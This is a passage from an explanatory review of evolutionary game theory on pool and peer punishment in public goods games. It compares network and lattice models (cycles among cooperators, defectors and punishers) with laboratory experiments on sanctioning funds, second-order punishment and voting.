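Weak fines work less well on the network. At β=1.2, a defector next to a punisher must be fined in an average of 4.58 of its five games for punishing to spread. Random groups reach this average once punishers make up 46% of the population. On the network, the same share of punishers leads to an average of only 4.31 fines, because defectors cluster too and some of their groups contain no punisher. The two guaranteed fines matter little here, since most groups would have included a punisher anyway.

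When punishers are rare, almost all fines are the guaranteed ones, so the network helps them. The two effects balance at a fine of about 1.47, so clustering helps rare punishers get started when fines are higher than this but protects defectors when fines are lower.

### Where does the cycle come from?

Above β*, each strategy can invade one of the others:

- Punishers invade defectors because of the fines.
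- Cooperators invade punishers because they save the fee of 0.7 in every game.
- Defectors invade cooperators because no punishers are left to have them fined.

All three steps are the same with an additive fine above its own threshold, so the cycle does not require a nonlinear fine. It depends on the fixed fee, which gives cooperators an advantage over punishers even when there are no defectors. The rule that one punisher is enough changes only how large the fine must be.

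The cycle's swings keep growing, so the population comes ever closer to consisting of a single strategy before the next one takes over. Wang and colleagues list only rest points at which at least one strategy is absent, but their equations also have one with all three strategies. At β=5, it lies at about 60% cooperators, 37% defectors and 3% punishers. It is unstable, so a population that starts nearby spirals away from it. Dulac's criterion with the function 1/(x_C x_D x_O), a standard test for repeating orbits, shows that the equations have none, so the swings cannot level off.

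Each round eventually takes about 4.3 times as long as the one before. Each stay near all-C also lasts almost ten times as long as the preceding stay near all-O, because the fines make defectors so rare that they take a long time to recover.

In the equations, each strategy always returns, but on a finite network one of them would eventually die out. If cooperators disappear first, punishers win, and if punishers disappear first, defectors win. If defectors disappear first, cooperators replace the punishers. Whether the cycle can last depends on whether different parts of the network can be at different stages at the same time, which the equations leave out.

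### Why peer punishers do not cycle

Wang and colleagues apply the same method to peer punishment, with α now paid for each defector punished. Rare peer punishers invade defectors if β exceeds

[(k+1)/3] × [c + kα − rc/(k+1)] − α

With α=0.7, the threshold for peer punishment is 4.63, much higher than the 1.83 for a fund with equally additive fines. This is because a peer punisher surrounded by defectors has to pay to punish nearly all of them.

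But once the defectors are gone, peer punishers earn as much as cooperators, so neither strategy displaces the other. At β=5, any mixture with more than about 2.4% peer punishers can resist a few defectors. A strong enough fine therefore leads to a population of cooperators and peer punishers rather than a cycle. Because of its fixed fee, pool punishment has a lower threshold here but a less stable outcome.

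As with the fund, a network does not always help peer punishers. For fines below 0.9, they need a larger initial share on the network than in random groups.

### Simulations on a square lattice

Szolnoki and colleagues simulated pool punishment on networks in 2011, long before this theory existed. Their players occupy a square grid whose opposite edges are joined, and each belongs to five groups of five. Each player starts as a cooperator, defector or punisher with equal probability. A player copies a random neighbour with a probability that depends on the difference in their total payoffs. Selection is much stronger than in the theory, so players usually copy a neighbour who earns clearly more. The largest grids have 25 million players.

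Clusters help cooperators more when selection is strong. On this grid, cooperators can then coexist with defectors without punishment if r exceeds about 3.74, whereas weak selection would require r to exceed 5. Szolnoki and colleagues therefore chose two values of r below 3.74 and one just above it. The table shows their results at low fees.

| r | Fee (α) | Outcomes as the fine rises |
|---|---|---|
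| 2.0 | 0.01 | Only defectors; defectors and punishers; only punishers; a cycle of all three |
| 3.5 | 0.01 | Only defectors; defectors and punishers; a cycle of all three |
| 3.8 | 0.05 | Cooperators and defectors; defectors and punishers; cycles of all three |

Punishers can survive among defectors by forming compact clusters, and sometimes they take over. Unlike in well-mixed populations, they can do this without fining cooperators. But when fines are high and the fee is low enough, the three strategies end up in a cycle. In the equations, the swings grow until one strategy disappears, but on the grid each strategy always survives somewhere because patches of all three constantly invade one another.

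### Why higher fines can mean fewer punishers

At r=2 and a fee of 0.01, punishers become less common as the fine rises within the cyclic phase. Higher fines weaken defectors, so defectors limit cooperators less, and cooperators displace punishers. A higher fee can make punishers more common, because punishment then harms defectors less and defectors limit cooperators more. Ecologists call this effect "survival of the weakest", and it also occurs in simpler rock-paper-scissors models.

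At r=3.8, the effect can be stronger. As the fine rises with a fee of 0.1, punishers first replace cooperators, then share the grid with them in a cycle, and finally disappear. Defection is lowest at an intermediate fine, just before cooperators return. Under peer punishment, by contrast, a large enough fine always eliminates defectors on the same grid.

The change from cooperators to punishers at r=3.8 is abrupt and requires little direct contact between the two. Each competes separately with defectors for space, and the more successful one takes over. This indirect competition lets punishers displace cooperators, even though punishers would lose to cooperators in a population without defectors.

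### A cycle with an alliance

Szolnoki and colleagues found a second kind of cycle at r=3.5 and a fee of 0.4, when the fine was between about 0.61 and 0.66. In this cycle, a stable mixture of defectors and punishers invades areas with only defectors, cooperators invade the mixture, and defectors invade the cooperators.

With the same r and fee, the ordinary cycle begins at a fine of about 1.30. Just above that value, defectors occupy nearly the whole grid, with scattered islands of the other two strategies. Islands of punishers grow and islands of cooperators shrink. A cooperator island survives only if it touches a punisher island before it disappears and takes that island over. Defectors then break up the cooperator island into smaller ones, and the process starts again.

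Just below 1.30, this fails too often for all three strategies to survive. The oscillations then grow, as in the equations, until one strategy dies out. Punishers take over the grid if the cooperators die out, and defectors take over if the punishers do, so the same parameters can lead to either outcome.

### How a small grid can mislead

The apparent result can depend on the size of the grid and on how the strategies are first arranged. At r=2, with a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, Szolnoki and colleagues started a grid of 390 by 390 players at random, and punishers took over within 1,000 rounds. When they started the same grid with large blocks of each strategy, the three-strategy cycle appeared instead.

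When a simulation started with an area of punishers next to an area with the cycle, the cycle spread through the whole grid, which shows that it was the more stable result. The cycle can also arise from a random start, but only on a grid larger than about 1,500 by 1,500. On a small grid, the punishers eliminate their rivals before the cycle can form. A researcher who simulated only 150,000 players from a random start would therefore wrongly conclude that pool punishment had solved the problem of free-riding.

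The alliance cycle is even harder to find. From a random start, cooperators usually die out too quickly for it to appear, even on grids of more than 5,000 by 5,000. The remaining defectors and punishers look stable, but a 10 by 10 block of cooperators is enough to start the cycle.

### How well does the theory match the simulations?

Wang and colleagues describe the agreement between the theory and the simulations as qualitative. Both predict a cycle when the fine is high and the fee is low, and only defectors when the fee is too high. But the numbers differ considerably. The formula for β* gives 1.75 both for r=2 with a fee of 0.1 and for r=3.5 with a fee of 0.4. In the simulations, the cycle already exists at 0.79 in the first case and begins at about 1.30 in the second. The theory also predicts that no mixture of only defectors and punishers will last, but such mixtures repeatedly persist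 in the simulations.

Weak selection is one reason for the difference. Under weak selection, clusters form by random copying and the game does not affect their shape. In the simulations, payoffs help determine where clusters form and how compact they are.

Pair approximation is probably another. It assumes that paths branching out from a player never meet again, but on a square grid they do. Where punishers and defectors meet along a straight front, a defector at the front pays a fine in its own game, in the game of the punisher opposite, and in the games of its two neighbours along the front, who also face punishers. It is therefore fined in four of its five games, compared with the two that pair approximation guarantees.

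This count matches one detail of the simulations. As copying errors become rare, Szolnoki and colleagues find that the boundary between all-D and all-O approaches a line along which the fee rises by 4/5 of any increase in the fine. Punishers pay the fee in five games and defectors at a straight front pay the fine in four, which gives the same ratio. (The count does not predict where the line starts, which depends on contributions and on how irregular the front is.)

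The theory also assumes that the network has no triangles, in which two neighbours share a third neighbour. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026), a review of this research, points out that pair approximation misses the effect of triangles in public goods games. Wang and colleagues reply in part that triangles seem to make no difference to two-strategy games under pairwise comparison. This may not carry over to pool punishment, because if a punisher and a defector have a common neighbour, that neighbour hosts a third game in which the defector has to pay, and the count of two no longer holds.

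Finally, every player in the theory has the same number of neighbours. Real social networks have hubs, which take part in larger games and in more of them. A punishing hub could have many defectors fined at once, but it would also pay more fees, and we cannot tell from β* which effect is larger.

### Fining cooperators and balancing the fund

Second-order punishment can stop the cycle by removing the cooperators' advantage. Perc models a population-wide fund in which cooperators pay a fraction of the fine that defectors pay, with players on the same kind of square grid as in the 2011 simulations.

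The only difference between cooperators and punishers is then that cooperators pay a fine and punishers pay a fee, and the strategy that pays less wins. In one pair of simulations, r was 4, the fee was 0.2 per game, and cooperators paid half a defector's fine. With a defector's fine of 0.398, punishers died out and cooperators coexisted with defectors. With a fine of 0.402, cooperators died out and punishers coexisted with defectors. The two populations looked almost the same after 100 rounds but had completely diverged by round 10,000.

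The fine on cooperators determines whether they or the punishers win, and the switch occurs exactly at the point calculated for a well-mixed population. Perc's conclusion that spatial structure can solve the second-order free-rider problem therefore overstates the role of structure. Structure does matter, because it allows punishers to coexist with defectors. In a well-mixed population with these additive payoffs, one of the two would eliminate the other.

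Whether such a fund can pay its way depends on how many defectors remain. Perc assumes that imposing a fine costs the fund as much as the fine itself. In a population of punishers and defectors, the fees cover this cost if

x_D ≤ α/(α+β)

The fund can support fewer defectors when cooperators pay a smaller fine. If cooperators pay the same fine as defectors, the fine only has to exceed the fee to eliminate the cooperators. The fund can then remain solvent with almost half the population defecting, as it does in some of the simulations. If cooperators pay half as much as defectors, the full fine must be more than twice the fee, and the fund can remain solvent only if less than a third of the population defects.

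In the same simulations, the fund is never solvent where even a small share of cooperators persists. Perc infers from this that second-order free-riders endanger institutions more than defectors do. But a few cooperators would have little effect on the budget. The fund is insolvent in these cases because, in this model, cooperators survive only where they have eliminated all the punishers, so nobody pays the fees.

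### Punishment that depends on the neighbourhood

In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) ask whether punishers do better if they adapt to their surroundings. They simulate peer punishment on a square grid with two kinds of punishers. One always imposes the same fine. The other adapts, doubling both the fine and its own cost in groups where at least half the members contribute. In a second version of the model, the adaptive punishers instead double the fine where most members defect.

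Doubling the fine in cooperative groups works better than doubling it among defectors. With r=2.5 and a cost of 0.4 for each act of punishment, defectors dominate until the basic fine reaches about 0.46. Just above that, the adaptive punishers jump from almost none to about 80% of the population. Across the parameters that Lee and colleagues tested, the fine needed to eliminate defectors is 10–20% lower than in the reverse version. Punishers who double their efforts among defectors bear high costs where they are outnumbered, and they lose out to punishers whose fines never change. Those who double their efforts in cooperative groups concentrate their punishment at the edges of cooperative clusters, where a few defectors face many contributors.

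Unlike ordinary peer punishment, this involves a higher-order interaction. In a group of five, the doubling starts with the third contributor, so one punisher's effect on a defector depends on how many others contribute. Both versions of the model have this property, so comparing them shows that it matters where punishment becomes stronger, but does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

The initial arrangement also matters in these simulations. On 1,200 by 1,200 grids, populations that started in single-strategy blocks still differed after 100,000 rounds from those that started at random. Lee and colleagues used random starts and had players very occasionally switch to a random strategy, so that no strategy was lost permanently. Without the side-by-side comparisons of the 2011 study, it is harder to tell which of the two outcomes is more stable.

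A population can also be structured by who punishes whom, even if everyone meets at random. In *Punishment in bipartite societies*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide a well-mixed population into two sets, and cooperators fine only defectors from the other set. When fines and r are both low, this promotes cooperation more than fining all defectors does, provided that the two sets punish each other equally. If one set punishes less, defectors spread in the other and eventually undermine cooperation in both. Clustering does not explain the advantage, because groups form at random.

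## What do people do when they can fund a punishment pool?

In laboratory experiments, few people pay into a fund that fines only defectors, but most do if it also fines those who don't pay into it. Toshio Yamagishi ran the first public goods experiment with a sanctioning fund in 1986. Players in groups of four could pay into a fund that fined the lowest contributor in proportion to the fund's size. Strong fines raised contributions, and people who distrusted others paid more into the fund.

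### Fines that grow with each payer

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, put 100 participants into fixed groups of five. Each round, a player could stay out for €0.40 or join a public goods game with a contribution of €0.50 and a multiplication factor of 3.1. In the pool version, players decided whether to pay a €0.50 fee before they knew who had contributed. Each payer added €1.00 to every defector's fine. Six groups had only the pool, six had only peer punishment, and eight had both.

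After some practice, the groups played ten rounds without second-order punishment and fifteen with it. In the pool-only groups, few players paid into the pool at first. Once the pool also fined non-payers, most of the group paid in 83% of the last ten rounds, although with six groups this is not significantly above half. In the groups with both pool and peer punishment, the figure was 87.5%, which is significantly above half, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

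Second-order punishment also lowered the average payoff in the pool-only groups by about a third, to roughly €0.51. If all five players contribute, each earns €1.05 before fees, so a player who pays the €0.50 fee keeps €0.55 even when there is nobody to fine.

Second-order punishment always came last in this experiment, so experience might explain part of its effect. In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by testing pools with and without second-order punishment on separate groups. They divided 238 students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, which played for 50 rounds. Each round, players chose between a game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with a pool, and staying out. A contribution of 1 was tripled and benefited only the other players in that game. Each pool punisher paid a fee of 0.5, which added 1 to every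 fine. In half of the groups, the pool also fined contributors who did not pay the fee.

| | Pool fines defectors only | Pool fines non-payers too |
|---|---|---|
| Players choosing the pool, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Players choosing the pool, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Decisions in the pool game to pay the fee | 5% | 99% |
| All decisions that contributed to a public good | 49% | 88% |
| Groups that settled on the pool | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
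| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Peer punishment was more durable than Zhang and colleagues had expected. In the groups with second-order pool punishment, players chose to punish in only 9% of their decisions in the peer game, yet free-riding in that game stayed at 16%.

In two experiments from 2011, by Kamei and colleagues and by Markussen and colleagues, participants chose between formal and informal sanctions. The formal sanctions, which did not cover non-payers, fared poorly.

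### An experiment in which one payer is enough

Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, tested a fund that a single payer can activate. If at least one player paid, every defector lost €1.00, and further payments did not increase the fine. In Kiel, 125 biology students played in groups of five, with the same contribution, multiplication factor and income for staying out as in the 2012 experiment.

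The experiment differed in two ways from the one-is-enough rule in the models of Szolnoki and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues. Payers shared most of the cost, so a lone payer paid €0.50, while each of five payers paid €0.14. Before deciding whether to contribute, players also learned whether anyone had paid for the fund, so a fund could deter defection within the same round.

The next table shows what a player gains by paying, assuming that all five take part and contribute only when there is a fund. With second-order punishment, the fee was slightly higher and non-payers lost €1.00.

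| Other players who pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund fines defectors only | €0.55 | −€0.28 | −€0.20 | −€0.16 | −€0.14 |
| Fund fines non-payers too | €0.50 | €0.70 | €0.78 | €0.83 | €0.85 |

The game in the first row is a volunteer's dilemma. In the second row, paying is best whatever the others do, so the fund doesn't need a critical mass of supporters. In the models with fixed strategies, by contrast, a lone punisher among defectors loses even with second-order punishment.

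Hilbe and colleagues calculated that self-interested players in the volunteer's dilemma would pay into the punishment pool 25.6% of the time, but only about 9% did. With second-order punishment, 88% paid, contributions rose from 61% to 97%, and average payoffs rose from €0.63 to €0.86.

Many people also contributed without any threat of a fine. If 9% of players pay into the fund, a group of five has 0.46 payers on average, so a fund can exist in at most 46% of rounds. Players contributed 61% of the time, so at least a quarter of contributions came from people who knew nobody had paid.

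People may be more willing to punish after an offence than to pay in advance. In the theft experiment described earlier, from *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, a single victim could recover everyone's money. When acting was worthwhile for a lone volunteer and equally costly for all three victims, at least one of them acted after 73% of thefts, compared with a predicted 65%. Even when acting cost more than the victim could recover, somebody acted after 44% of thefts. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so timing may not be the only reason.

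### Can the other experiments test the one-is-enough rule?

| Experiment | Group size | Fee | How the fine depends on payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi | 4 | Chosen by the player | Proportional to the fund, lowest contributor only |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 5 | €0.50 | Proportional: €1.00 per payer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 14 | 0.5 | Proportional: 1 per payer |
| Hilbe and colleagues | 5 | €0.50 alone, less if shared | Step: €1.00 if anyone pays |

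None of these experiments requires a minimum of two or more payers, as in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model.

The proportional experiments cannot show how a step would change behaviour, and with these fines the change might be small. In the 2012 experiment, contributing has a net cost of €0.19, so a single payer's €1.00 fine is more than enough to deter a self-interested defector who expects it. If four co-players each pay independently with the same probability, contributing is worthwhile when that probability is above 4.8% under the proportional rule, or 5.1% if one or more payers trigger a single €1.00 fine. An experiment would need a smaller fine per payer to distinguish the rules.

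The experiment by Hilbe and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the step either, because it differed from the 2012 experiment in the fee and in what players knew, as well as in the fine. The step is not needed to explain the higher payoffs under second-order punishment. If everyone contributes and pays the fee, nobody is fined under either rule, and each player earns €0.90 instead of €0.55 because the fee is €0.15 instead of €0.50.

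### What if the fund can run out of money?

In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, a single fee can pay for fines on a whole group. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, consider this kind of punishment unusually effective for its cost. They attribute it to the 2012 experiment, but that experiment's methods section specifies €1.00 per payer. In their own experiment, the fund punished one person at a time until its money ran out.

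Groups of four played 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens that they could contribute to a public good, where contributions were multiplied by 1.6, and another 9 that they could pay into the punishment fund. A player who contributed all 20 tokens got 8 of them back, so a defector saved 12. In the first version, each token in the fund removed one token from the punished player. One full payer could impose a fine of 9, which is too small to deter a lone defector, while two could impose 18. In the second version, each token removed three, so one full payer could impose a fine of 27.

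With the weaker fund, the results depended on whom it punished first. When it started with the lowest contributors to the public good, it often ran out of money before reaching people who hadn't paid into the fund, and few people supported it. When it started with those who had paid least into the fund, support was high, and enough money remained to punish low contributors. With the stronger fund, both orders produced high contributions.

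Ozono and colleagues also tested a weak fund that punished only those who didn't support it. Players paid into the fund but contributed little to the public good. A punishment institution can therefore be stable without producing the cooperation that would justify it. The researchers warn of tyranny if the fund's governor keeps the unspent money.

### Would people vote for second-order punishment?

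After participants had played under both rules, Hilbe and colleagues let them choose one for the last 15 rounds. In ten groups, players chose individually each round and interacted only with those who had made the same choice. In the other fifteen groups, players held one secret vote, and the majority's choice applied to the whole group for all 15 rounds.

| | Individual choice each round | One binding majority vote |
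|---|---|---|
| Groups initially favouring second-order punishment | 2 of 10 | 12 of 15 |
| Share of decisions made under second-order punishment | 36% | 80% |
| Average payoff per round | €0.64 | €0.86 |

All ten groups in the first column had previously earned more with second-order punishment. In questionnaires, players in these groups tended to say they had hoped everyone would play fair without it. Support then grew from 20% of players in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five.

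Hilbe and colleagues conclude that democracy helps people commit themselves to a beneficial institution. But a majority vote, unlike an individual choice, bound others and lasted for 15 rounds. The researchers suggest that either difference could have mattered. Holding a majority vote before every round would help separate their effects.

Later work suggests that voting is not a general solution. *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* (2022) combines a model with a comparison of existing experiments. It finds that people can adopt costly punishment by voting, but free-riding threatens the institution if the people who decide on it are not the same group that shares the public good.

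*Inherited Institutions* reports an experiment in which one generation of participants either voted on a system of fines or had it assigned at random, and a second generation inherited the result. Adopting the system by vote did not in itself make it more effective for the second generation, but rejecting it by vote may have had lasting negative effects.

### How well do the models predict behaviour?

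The models correctly predict that second-order free-riding undermines a pool, but most of these experiments never had a well-funded pool to undermine. Hilbe and colleagues came closest to testing this erosion. In the sequence given in their instructions, players finished one block with second-order punishment and began the next without it. Most players had paid into the pool under the first rule, but few did under the second. However, the rules changed suddenly in this experiment, whereas in the models cooperators gradually replace punishers under the same rules.

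Second-order punishment stabilised the pool in all three experiments that compared player-funded pools with and without it. Sigmund and colleagues predicted that pool punishment would displace peer punishment when second-order punishment was present. The 2012 experiment fit this prediction well, but the experiment by Zhang and colleagues fit it only partly, as three of nine groups settled on peer punishment. The predicted loss of efficiency does not hold for every pool, because sharing the fee can make a fully funded pool cheap.

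Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on copying. After each round, they showed players what every strategy in their group had earned and gave them 15 seconds to choose a game. Of 2,850 switches, 71% were to a strategy that was earning more, and 60% were to the one earning most. There were nine strategies, so a player switching at random would pick the highest-earning one about one time in eight.

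This fits the models' assumption, but people who worked out the best strategy for themselves would often make the same switches. The short time limit and the display of payoffs also encouraged copying. Copying does not fully explain the move towards the pool, because players who paid into it earned 4.49 on average, less than the 4.77 earned by contributors who did not punish in the peer game. These averages combine nine groups, so they may hide differences within the groups that switched.

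### How far do these results generalise?

The experiments lasted between 15 and 50 rounds, while the models describe the long run. If few people pay within ten rounds, the pool has a problem, but fifteen rounds of stable payment do not show that it will last. Zhang and colleagues did not tell players when the game would end, so they were less likely to change their behavior because the end was near, but peer punishment was still declining slowly after 50 rounds in that experiment.

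Most participants were also students, often from a single course. Hilbe and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment on a related institution, in which Baldassarri and Grossman found that Ugandan farmers contributed more under elected authorities than under randomly chosen ones. But the farmers did not have to fund a pool, so this result supports the value of elections more than the prediction about second-order free-riders.

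Wording might matter too, because the experiments in Germany described the fee as a tax for policing, and people may feel obliged to pay taxes. But few people paid under the same wording when there was no penalty for refusing.

Experimenters also chose the fees and fines, so they could make a pool look attractive or wasteful. Traulsen and colleagues used an inefficient pool to see whether people preferred stability to higher payoffs. Their result shows that people can end up with a costly institution, but it doesn't show that institutions must be costly. In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) had group members fund a leader who decided whom to punish. Some leaders punished both defectors and non-supporters, and their groups cooperated well. Others punished only non-supporters and profited from the payments.

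In the main pool experiments, the rules determine whom the fund fines. In peer-punishment experiments, some people punish contributors, and some punished players retaliate. Zhang and colleagues excluded both behaviours, along with corrupt authorities, because they wanted to compare idealised institutions. These exclusions probably make peer punishment look better, since it is more prone to feuds, but they also protect the pool from leaders who abuse it. Engelmann and Nikiforakis designed a peer-punishment experiment with few such restrictions, in which players can retaliate, punish non-punishers and wait to see what others do. A comparable test of pool punishment would also have to allow whoever controls the fund to fine contributors or keep the money.
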